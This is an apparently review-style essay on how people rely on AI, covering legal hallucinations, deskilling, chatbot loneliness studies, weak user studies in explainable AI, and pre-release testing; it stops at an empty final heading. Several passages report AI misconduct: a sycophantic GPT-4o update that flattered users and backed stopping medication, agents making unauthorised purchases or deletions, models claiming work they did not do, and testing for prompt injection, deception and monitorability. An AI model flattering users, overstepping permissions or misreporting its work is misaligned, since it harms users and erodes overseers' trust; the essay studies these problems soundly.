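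*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* moved from simulations to real patients, who talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers worried that specialists would adopt the chatbot's assessment instead of making their own. A classifier did little better than guessing at distinguishing the notes of specialists who had received the chatbot's help from those of specialists who hadn't. History-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also showed no significant differences.

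The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct copying, and it is reassuring, because widespread copying should have left some trace. But specialists who ignored the chatbot would have written much the same notes as those who weighed its advice carefully. The comparison also pools all the notes, so it can't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong, which is when laboratory studies find overreliance.

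### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers provide the most public record of professionals relying on AI output they didn't check. When an LLM writes a legal argument, it may cite a court decision that doesn't exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of rulings about such material. It contained 712 cases in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

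People representing themselves, rather than lawyers, made some of these mistakes. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counted the US decisions in the database that involved a lawyer and found 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October.

A made-up case is one of the easiest AI errors to detect, since a lawyer only has to look it up. Fok and Weld argued that an AI helps people when they can verify its answers, but court filings that cite made-up cases show that easy verification isn't enough if people don't do it. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, people checked more when the stakes were higher, yet some lawyers still don't check even though they risk fines and their reputations. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) describes one penalty, for a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.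 Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

People still need to check what specialised tools produce. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that look up real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. But Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most of the people who filed false material had used chatbots.

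Charlotin's count has started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mostly credits better AI, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. He may be right, since courts handle an enormous number of filings, but nobody knows how many were written with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from the database. It also contains only mistakes that a court noticed. Even when someone checks, a real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot than an invented one, so a shift from invented cases to misused real ones would lower the count even if lawyers checked no more carefully.

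### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

People who stop practising a skill because an AI does it for them may get worse at it and at noticing the AI's mistakes. Bainbridge raised this worry about industrial operators in a 1983 article. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

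*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. The study included only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

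A drop of six percentage points is large, but the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, and had no centres without AI for comparison. The patients, the workload or the choice of examinations may also have changed. Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have got used to its help and paid less attention without it, rather than lost any skill. In that case, the effect could disappear within weeks. The doctors were all very experienced, so the study also can't show what happens to trainees who have always had the AI.

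Experiments on learning can answer a narrower question, because researchers can decide who gets the AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practise maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

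Adults learning a tool for work showed a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant didn't complete the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Some who asked the AI how things worked did well on the quiz, but they had chosen to use it that way, so they may simply have been keener to learn.

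The evidence on critical thinking is weaker. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. They reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had confidence in themselves. That fits the laboratory finding that self-confidence affects reliance. But the survey relied on people's memory of how much they had thought, and it is often sensible to think less about a task that the AI does well.

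These results should worry an organisation that counts on its staff to catch an AI's errors. The loan officer was useful to the bank because in ten cases out of 100 she was right when the tool was wrong. If she stops assessing applications herself, she may start getting some of those ten wrong, and the bank won't find out if it measures only how well she does with the tool. It could check by having her decide a few old cases without the tool every month.

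### A month of conversations

Chatbots may also affect people's lives outside the task. A lonely person might feel better after talking to one, or might come to depend on it and see less of their friends. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied these effects in 981 people over four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

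People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end of the study, and socialised less with others. This is the study's best-known result, but the researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

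The randomised comparisons gave less dramatic results. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent. Designers therefore can't assume that steering people away from personal subjects will protect them. Researchers could test whether heavy use does harm by encouraging a randomly chosen group of heavy users to cut down, then comparing them with the rest over several months.

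### Changes that a short study would miss

A study of a single session can't show whether its results will last. People might learn to use explanations well after seeing hundreds of outcomes, as Berger and colleagues hope, or they might stop reading the explanations. A forced pause might still make people think after years of use, or they might learn to look away until it ends. Nobody has followed the same users for long enough to find out which happens.

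How trust changes over time is almost as uncertain. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of research on high-stakes decisions, finds that few studies measured whether people relied on a system less after it got worse, or whether their trust changed as its performance did. When people reported less trust, their behaviour didn't consistently change to match. In the older automation experiments that Lee and See describe, by contrast, trust predicted much of operators' reliance.

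After about five years with the tool, staff in Allegheny County told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with its scores less often than they used to. They had grown used to it, but they had also stopped believing that anyone would act on their objections. The county could have mistaken this for growing trust if it had looked only at the override figures.

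## Which user-facing problems are studied, and which are neglected?

In most experiments on explanations and reliance, an adult, usually recruited online, spends one session answering questions that each have a known right answer. Exceptions include studies of nurses, hotline staff and radiologists. Many papers that propose or use explanation methods involve no users, although estimates of how many differ widely.

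### How many explanation papers include a test with people?

The lowest estimate of the share of explainable AI papers that test their methods with people is 0.7%, from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or something similar. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The researchers excluded 16 as off topic and checked the other 237 by hand. They found that 128 included a test with people, which is 54% of the papers they checked and 0.7% of the 18,254.

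The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" followed by one of a few words, such as "test", "trial" or "interview", but not "study". It didn't look for "participants" either, so it would have missed an abstract that said only that the researchers "ran a user study with 200 participants". *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) used broader terms in three databases, including Scopus, and found 220 papers with user studies published by July 2022. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607. Dividing 607 by 18,254 gives 3.3%, but this is a rough figure because the two numbers come from different searches.

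The 18,254 papers also vary widely. Some propose explanations for people like the loan officer, while others may only use an existing method to check a model, which doesn't require a user study. Surveys of narrower groups have found higher shares of papers that tested with users. Nauta and colleagues found user tests in one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, and Wells and Bednarz found them in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning (both cited by Suh and colleagues). Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in about 11% of 617 papers. The true share depends on which papers should have included a test, but it is a minority in every count. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their own figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%.

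They also stress that 109 of the 237 papers they checked had no test with people, despite wording that suggested one. Some presented their method as explainable by design and therefore not in need of a test. Others used human feedback only to train the model, or compared its output with human labels. An abstract that mentions human feedback in training doesn't necessarily claim that anyone understood the result, so not all of the 109 papers made an unsupported claim.

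### Weak tests

Many of the 128 papers that tested explanations with people used tests the explanation could hardly have failed, so the results are worth little. Researchers asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained obvious mistakes. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several others relied on two or three experts.

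Pičulin and colleagues found similar problems in the 607 papers they reviewed. Most lacked a comparison with a baseline, placebo explanations, a discussion of limitations or enough detail to reproduce the study, and their participants and settings had little in common with real use.

Two earlier results show why these comparisons matter. Without a group that saw only the AI's answer and confidence, Bansal and colleagues' highlighted words would have seemed to help with the beer reviews. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, even highlighting random words raised accuracy.

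Sample size is another weak point. Peters and Carman found that 194 of the 220 papers they reviewed gave no reason for their sample size. A study that is too small can easily miss a real effect, and its estimate of any effect it does find will be very uncertain.

Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the 220 papers drew at least one conclusion about users or people in general, rather than only about the participants studied. Among papers with statistical results, those with broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples than the others, although they did once papers that had not been peer reviewed were excluded. A single sentence was enough for a paper to count as overgeneralising, such as "Explanations lead people to view errors as being 'less incorrect'", which Peters and Carman would change to say that explanations *led participants* to do so. Some of the 150 papers were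 therefore probably using the condensed style of an abstract, but a designer or regulator who reads only the abstract may take such a sentence literally.

### The usual participants and tasks

Reviews of reliance experiments give a more detailed picture.

| Feature | How common | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Lay participants | 20 of 22 studies | Raees and Papangelis |
| Participants from crowdworking sites | 47 of 71 articles | Eckhardt and colleagues |
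| Participants with expertise in the subject | 9 of 71 articles | Eckhardt and colleagues |
| Simulated AI, or real AI output picked by hand | 48 of 71 articles | Eckhardt and colleagues |
| Task with an objectively right answer | 64 of 74 tasks | Eckhardt and colleagues |
| No feedback on performance | 54 of 71 articles | Eckhardt and colleagues |

The figure for feedback may be too low. According to Berger and colleagues, the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) found that only 6 of 124 studies told participants the correct answers. Eckhardt and colleagues counted feedback more broadly, including, for example, a driving game in which players could tell the automatic car had done well because it didn't crash.

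Raees and Papangelis report that about 45% of the newer studies they reviewed gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. About half of the studies acknowledged this kind of mismatch as a limitation. The average study had about 309 participants, so the typical problem was the choice of participants rather than the sample size.

Tasks taken from real work can lose much of what makes the work difficult. Loan applications are one of the most common tasks in this research, perhaps because machine learning researchers already use data on loans with known outcomes. But Eckhardt and colleagues point out that defaults often have causes outside the application. Someone who was a good risk may lose her job a year later and default, and the experiment will count approving her loan as a mistake.

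In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, a review presented at the main HCI conference, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that the field largely overlooks the need to reproduce realistic decisions. They also conclude that engaging with AI advice takes users effort. Researchers can easily underestimate that effort in a short experiment, where participants have nothing else to do.

A simulated AI can also make an experiment unrealistic. Of the 71 articles, 29 used advice that researchers had written and attributed to an AI. In some of these 29, the advice was always right, which made it impossible to observe overreliance.

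### Western samples and general conclusions

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) examined 206 papers from the same search to find out where the participants lived. Ninety-nine papers didn't include this information. Of the other 107 papers, 87 had participants only from Western, rich, industrialised democracies, which have about 12% of the world's population. Eleven had mixed samples, and nine had participants only from other countries. Fifty-three papers had participants from the United States, and 13 had participants from the United Kingdom, the next most common country.

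Only 13 of the 206 papers acknowledged that culture might affect how people respond to explanations. Of the papers that named a country, 75 drew general conclusions, and 63 of these had tested only Western participants. Thirty-two of the 34 literature reviews did not mention the problem.

Peters and Carman argue that culture could affect which explanations work. In psychological studies, people in countries such as the United States tended to explain someone's behaviour by that person's beliefs, attitudes or character, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often cited circumstances, duties or social roles. The first group might say that a nurse is helping a patient because she is kind, and the second that she is doing so because it is her job.

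One learning program told students that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. It could instead have said that the exercise suited most other students at that level. None of the 206 papers compared people's responses to these two types of explanation, and about 89% tested explanations based on the model's internal workings.

This is a good reason to run the comparison, but Peters and Carman acknowledge that the result is unknown. The psychological studies were about explaining what people do, and users may not expect the same kind of explanation from a loan tool. The distinction is also harder to apply to software. Peters and Carman treat the features that affected a model's output as internal, but those features may be facts about the applicant's circumstances, such as missed payments or a recent job loss.

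Their figures are stronger evidence that research is lacking than that users differ. They cite a 2022 review by Okolo and colleagues, which found only three papers on explainable AI that involved communities in the Global South. The study of eye screening in Thai clinics is one of the best examples of what such work can add, because tests only in well-equipped clinics could easily have missed the system's main problems.

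### Time, mistakes and other people

The clearest gap is in research on long-term use. Eckhardt and colleagues describe long-term effects as "entirely absent" from the 71 articles they reviewed, which run to the end of 2023. Most of those articles also averaged reliance over a whole session, which hides any learning during it. The four-week chatbot trial described earlier is a later exception, but it measured loneliness and dependence, not whether people got better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

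Researchers have also paid little attention to what people do after an AI fails. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that seeing a model's mistakes can make people abandon it even when it outperforms them. A designer would want to know how long this lasts and what brings people back. Eckhardt and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leffrang and colleagues on how users recover from bad advice, but describe such work as rare. They found no work on how people react to error messages or nonsensical advice, although this kind of failure was an everyday problem in the Thai clinics.

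Almost all reliance experiments test people one at a time. In one exception, mentioned by Eckhardt and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had people work in groups, using AI advice to judge whether defendants would reoffend. The newer trivia tournaments with AI teammates are another exception. Neither reproduces the power some people have over others in an organisation. The best evidence on that comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff felt pressure not to override the AI tool too often.

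### Questions with no agreed answer

Only 10 of the 74 tasks in Eckhardt and colleagues' review had no objectively right answer. Some were matters of taste, such as choosing music, and two were ethical. In one of the ethical tasks, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose who should receive a donor kidney, based on how long each patient had waited, how advanced the disease was and whether the patient had been a donor before. The system worked out from people's first choices how much weight they gave each factor. It then showed them these weights next to the AI's, and they chose again while seeing the AI's recommendation.

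This design lets researchers study reliance when there is no agreed correct answer to score people against. They can see whether people follow an AI that shares their priorities more readily than one that doesn't. They could also check whether people still agree with their choice a week later. Eckhardt and colleagues object to treating such questions as purely subjective, as if choosing a patient were like choosing a song. People can give reasons for an ethical choice and can be mistaken about the facts behind it.

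Many everyday uses of chatbots are closer to the kidney task than to judging beer reviews. Someone who asks whether to leave a job needs help working out what matters to them, as Benk and Sokol's hiker did, and the usual measures of reliance would not show whether they got that help.

### People missing from the samples

The usual measures of reliance assess the person who sees the AI's advice. In experiments on loan decisions, the applicant is only a set of facts on a screen, so researchers can't learn from her whether the explanation was useful or whether she could correct a mistake. The trial of risk scores in Northampton County went further than most by tracking what happened to the children, but its main outcomes don't measure whether parents understood the decisions or could challenge them.

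Studies rarely include children as users either, partly because the crowdworking sites that supply most participants are for adults. The experiment with Turkish high school students is an exception, but it was a study of learning, and younger children may not respond to AI as teenagers do. A seven-year-old might not understand what "70% confident" means, or that an AI with a friendly voice can be wrong.

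The reviews don't show how often disabled people take part in studies. Peters and Carman recorded participants' countries and, in their earlier paper, their expertise, while Eckhardt and colleagues recorded how researchers had recruited them, but none of these categories covers disability. Eckhardt and colleagues also found that explanations were always visual or written, and suggested trying sound. Screen-reading software can read a written explanation aloud, but a blind person can't use a heat map on a photograph unless the designer provides another version.

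Researchers have paid little attention even to basic differences between adults. None of the 71 articles examined how age or gender relates to reliance, and only a few examined expertise. In one of these, a chess study, explanations helped experts rely on the AI appropriately but made no difference to non-experts. If that holds for other tasks, experiments with lay participants may underestimate how much explanations can help professionals. However, the trial with hospital clinicians gives little reason to expect a large benefit.

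### Why the same design persists

Realistic studies are hard to run. An AIhub article (2023) describes an experiment in which working fraud analysts tried three popular explanation methods, none of which improved their decisions. The study was difficult to organise because the analysts had to take time from their normal work for repeated sessions. For their next project, on matching scientific papers to reviewers, the researchers started with substitute tasks and substitute users.

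Publishing also favours new methods. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) argues that computer science discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially studies in which the methods fail, because such papers propose nothing new. Consistent with this, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of explainability papers at leading conferences introduced a new method. A study showing that an existing method doesn't help doctors may be harder to publish than a new method, even if the study took much longer.

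These two reasons don't explain everything. The trial with 457 hospital clinicians shows that researchers can recruit professionals in large numbers, and reporting which country participants came from would take very little effort.

Access is a bigger obstacle to studying products people already use. An outside researcher can build an imitation chatbot, but usually can't change what a commercial one shows to a random half of its users, or see what those users did over the next six months. Mozilla got around this with its thousands of volunteers, but few research groups could recruit so many. The data on how people supervise Claude Code came from Anthropic, which sells it. Companies can run the long studies the field lacks, but they choose which results to publish.

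### What simple experiments do well

Field studies can't replace experiments on mazes and beer reviews, because an experimenter can plant a mistake and count who notices it. A bank can't approve bad loans to test whether its staff are paying attention. Random assignment also shows what caused a change. Vasconcelos and colleagues could vary the difficulty of the maze, the explanation and the bonus separately, but all three might change together in a real office.

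Some unrealistic features of these studies have a good reason. Few workplaces make people write down an answer before they see the AI's, but several measures of reliance depend on it. Eckhardt and colleagues found that researchers asked for a first answer in 36 of the 71 articles. Simulated advice lets researchers compare an AI that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time. Crowdworkers can also be suitable participants when the product is for the general public. In Peters and Carman's review, 152 of the 220 papers were about lay users only.

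Simple experiments are most useful for finding out why something happens. They are a poor guide to how large an effect will be in the workplace, and they can't reveal a problem that the researcher has excluded from the design, such as blame from a manager or an AI that gives no answer. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations* recommends running studies in succession, as medical researchers do, with small ones leading to larger ones. The typical experiment would make a sensible early study in such a series, but only 11 of the 220 papers described their study as preliminary or exploratory.

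Researchers could fill some of the gaps with ordinary online experiments by adding a placebo group, giving outcome feedback to a random half of the participants, or holding a second session a month later. Studying organisations, or the people affected by a decision, requires the cooperation of an employer or a company, and those who run the system may not want to hear the results.

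## Which user-facing problems are tested before release?

Before release, developers mostly test what a model writes or does, and much less often test how it affects the people who use it. OpenAI, for example, tests for replies that encourage emotional dependence, for factual errors and for agents that act without approval. Most of these tests use a stored conversation or a simulated user instead of a real person.

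Testing a model's answers can give very different results from testing what people do with them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. When given the scenarios directly, the LLMs named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using their usual sources. A developer who tested only the answers would have expected a large benefit.

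### Few safety tests involve people

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety tests into three layers. Capability tests cover what a system produces, human-interaction tests cover what people experience and do when they use it, and systemic tests cover its effects on society. For dangerous chemistry, a capability test would check whether the model gives out hazardous information. A human-interaction test might measure how often people using the model as a laboratory assistant accidentally make a dangerous compound.

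A review of all known tests of generative AI up to October 2023 found that most belonged to the capability layer. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) puts the human-interaction share below 10% and contrasts it with an earlier finding that 69% of real-world AI harms occurred in interactions between people and AI. This suggests a gap, but a share of published tests can't be directly compared with a share of reported harms, since a single good test could cover a very common harm. The testing figure is also several years old.

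Third parties do most of the testing after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources published after a model's release. Third parties produced 211 of them, and developers testing only their own models produced 17. In the other 20, developers tested their own models alongside other companies' models. These sources cover social impacts in general, so the figures don't show who tests for overreliance.

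Developers do run experiments with people when they are worried about misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes "human uplift trials", which measure how much an AI adds to what people can do in areas such as biological weapons or hacking. Companies and governments increasingly cite these trials in decisions about release. Similar tests of everyday use are scarce, but not because the methods are lacking. Developers could give ordinary people a medical or financial question, with or without the model, and count their mistakes.

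### What an interactive evaluation adds

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, argue that ordinary tests miss interaction harms, which arise from how people use a system over time rather than from a single output. Their main examples are emotional dependence, manipulation and overreliance. They note that cases involving AI companions and vulnerable users have led to lawsuits against major developers and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission.

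They criticise the usual tests because most examine only one reply to one prompt. A chatbot that flatters its user once probably does no harm, but one that does so in every reply for months might. Such tests can also miss behaviour that appears mainly later in a conversation, as expressions of emotion or a sense of self did in a 2025 study they cite.

The usual tests also don't account for differences between users, although models adapt to the person they seem to be talking to. Studies have found that models refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who seems to be asking, and that they respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English.

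The last weakness is that testing outputs can't measure their effect on people. Software can detect manipulative wording in a reply, but someone has to study readers to find out whether the reply changed their minds.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose designing a test in three steps. One of their examples is a person who relies on a sympathetic chatbot for mental health support and puts off getting professional help. A test for this could work as follows:

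1. **Choose a realistic scenario.** The tester specifies what the user wants and how they use the system. Here, someone under stress wants support and chats without a set task.
2. **Trace how the model could cause the harm.** Warm replies may make the user feel understood, which may make a therapist seem unnecessary. The tester could vary the warmth of the replies, then measure people's mood and whether they book an appointment.
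3. **Decide how people take part.** A company's chat logs show real use, but not what would have happened if the replies had been different. A controlled experiment can show this, but costs more and is less natural. Simulated users are cheaper and let the tester repeat a conversation with small changes.

A developer doesn't have to repeat the whole experiment for every model. If the experiment shows that a certain kind of reply makes people put off getting help, the developer can automatically test later models for such replies. Someone would still have to check occasionally that people react to them in the same way.

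### Time, cost and risk to participants

One objection to experiments with people is that they are slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than eleven weeks later, on 17 November. A three-month study that began with the first release would have ended after the second.

Such experiments can also need many participants. Suppose people accept 30% of a chatbot's wrong answers, and a new warning lowers this to 25%. If each person sees one wrong answer, researchers need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

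This is a good argument against running a long study of every model, but a weaker one against short experiments. Kim and colleagues tested source citations and expressions of doubt with a few hundred online participants, which a large company could easily afford. Some results also depend more on the interface than on the model. If people stop reading approval prompts after the first fifty, for example, a new model probably won't change that. Companies could study slower effects after release by giving a new feature to a randomly chosen group of users first.

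Another objection is that it may be wrong to expose people to a chatbot that researchers suspect is harmful. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend borrowing safeguards from other fields, such as debriefing participants, and using simulated users where the risk is greatest, as with young people or mental health. But a company that releases an untested chatbot exposes far more people to it, without debriefing them. The objection is therefore more a reason to keep trials small and stop them early if people get worse than a reason to skip them.

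Researchers disagree about how far simulated users can replace people. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that human-interaction tests always need human participants, and that simulated participants were not yet reliable enough for important decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues count a test as interactive if a realistic simulated user responds to the model over many turns. They cite evidence that simulations can be believable, but also evidence that LLMs misrepresent marginalised groups and make their members seem too alike.

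Tests with simulated users can show how a model behaves in its thirtieth reply, but not whether the conversation makes a person lonelier or leads them to put off seeing a doctor. Developers can therefore use simulations to find suspicious behaviour, but they still need to test with people to find out how that behaviour affects users.

Outside researchers often have to use public collections of conversations, which come from people who chose to share them and may not be typical. Ibrahim and colleagues add that even a good experiment measures effects on individuals and can miss changes in a profession or an institution.

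### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A test can involve people and still miss a problem if it measures the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one widely shared example, it supported a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

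OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic update. The update did well in automated tests, and a trial comparing a small number of its users with users of the old version suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the test scores and the trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

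The trial with users measured whether they liked the replies, and people often like to hear that they are right. The model's training had a similar flaw, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A better test would have asked people to discuss a bad plan with the chatbot, then counted how many still wanted to carry it out.

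OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users try new versions early. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a measurement. This last change addresses the failure most directly, because OpenAI had given too little weight to its testers' doubts.

### What OpenAI reports testing now

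In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. In the new tests, LLMs checked whether replies broke OpenAI's policies. The reduction therefore doesn't show how many users became less dependent on ChatGPT.

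In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows which user-facing problems one large developer now tests for. The table covers the card's chapters on model safety, health, factual errors, alignment and monitoring.

| Problem | What OpenAI tested | Who played the user |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Whether replies in long conversations broke its policy on unhealthy dependence | Simulated users |
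| Emotional reliance in under-18s | Whether replies kept to stricter limits for teenagers | Difficult examples, many based on real use |
| Factual errors | Whether the model made mistakes, including ones that users had reported in earlier models | Stored conversations |
| Honesty about its own work | Whether it claimed to have done or checked something when it hadn't | Written tasks |
| User control | Whether an agent bought, sent or deleted things without permission | Written tasks in simulated workplaces |
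| Sycophancy | No separate section | – |
| Overreliance | No separate section | – |
| Calibrated uncertainty | No separate section | – |
| Whether users understand explanations | No separate section | – |

A missing section doesn't prove that OpenAI ran no test. OpenAI may have left the results out or covered the problem under another heading. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025, for example, had a section on sycophancy.

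The emotional reliance test improves on single prompts by using simulated users. The conversation changes in response to the model's replies, and the test grades every reply, not just the last one. The test meets the part of Ibrahim and colleagues' definition that concerns long conversations, but it doesn't measure any effect on people.

The tests of user control have a similar limit. OpenAI gave agents ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. It ran the test with and without a policy that tells the agent when to ask for approval:

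| Model | Unwanted outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than the older model, and the policy made a large difference only for the older model. But the policy protects users only if they pay attention to the approval requests, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to reject a planted dangerous command. An agent could therefore ask for approval at the right moments and still buy the wrong ticket because its user approved the purchase.

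GPT-6 Astra also beat the older model in all six categories of tests for under-18s. A month later, the nonprofit Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its own testing found that the chatbot failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A model can be better than the last one and still not be good enough for children, so the two results are consistent. OpenAI warns that its tests use unusually hard cases, so its scores don't measure how often teenagers get harmful replies.

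OpenAI has also started to test how AI responds to problems that aren't emergencies. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a set of tests, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that includes everyday stress and difficult relationships. An October update from OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists MentalHealthBench alongside the tests with simulated users. The benchmark evaluates the AI's responses, so it can measure whether advice is good but not whether anyone feels better after following it.

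### What outside assessors look at

Other organisations test some of OpenAI's models, but mostly for different problems. For GPT-6 Astra, the security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in a web page or file could make the model do something harmful. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, tested the model's alignment. The institute also tested its monitorability, or how easily an overseer can detect bad behaviour, for instance from the model's written reasoning.

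SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biological misuse. SecureBio got access about three weeks before release and found that an early version, with some safeguards turned off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

So an outside test can lead to a change within weeks, while the developer can still fix the model. None of these assessments was mainly about how ordinary users behave. An assessor could use the same arrangement to test for overreliance by planting mistakes in a new model's answers and counting how many a few hundred people fail to catch.

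### Measuring overreliance on a chatbot

An assessor would first have to decide what counts as overreliance when people rewrite an answer or use only part of it. A later paper led by Ibrahim, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, suggests several measures. Researchers could compare an LLM's draft with the user's final text, sentence by sentence, or track whether an early suggestion shapes everything the user does later. They could also record whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions. Someone who relies heavily on a chatbot and never checks its answers may be at risk even if they have been right so far.

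For questions with no right answer, the paper proposes judging overreliance by outcomes, sometimes weeks later. By this measure, a person overrelies if they follow the LLM's advice and don't get the result they wanted. This would let researchers study advice about careers or relationships, but it confuses bad judgement with bad luck. Someone who takes sound advice to accept a job, then loses the job when the company fails, would count as having overrelied. Comparing large, randomly assigned groups would reduce the problem, since bad luck should affect each group about equally.

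The paper also tries to estimate how often reported harms involve overreliance. The researchers gave three LLMs the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. The incidents date from 2015 to 2025 and involve many kinds of AI. All three LLMs agreed that 147 of the incidents (11%) involved overreliance.

One of the researchers then labelled 100 incidents without seeing the LLMs' answers. The published figures imply the following results:

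| | Researcher: overreliance | Researcher: not overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs: overreliance | 26 | 11 |
| LLMs: not overreliance | 11 | 52 |

The researcher agreed with about 70% of the LLMs' positive labels and found overreliance in about 17% of the incidents the LLMs had labelled negative. If these rates held for the whole database, about 103 of the 147 positive labels would be right, and the LLMs would have missed about 208 other cases. About 23% of incidents would then involve overreliance, roughly twice the published figure.

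Even that estimate is unreliable. According to the paper, the sample contained 50 incidents with each label, which doesn't fit its own results. The researchers recommend using the labels only to describe broad trends. The database also contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported. A person who believes a wrong answer about their pension is probably less likely to end up in the news than a lawyer who cites an invented case.

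The paper argues that better models make measurement more important, because rarer and more convincing mistakes are harder to catch. That is plausible, but the total harm could still fall. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and people catch half of its mistakes, 5% of its answers mislead them. If it is wrong 1% of the time and people catch only a tenth of its mistakes, 0.9% do. Whether this reduces harm depends on how serious the remaining mistakes are.

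### What the rules require

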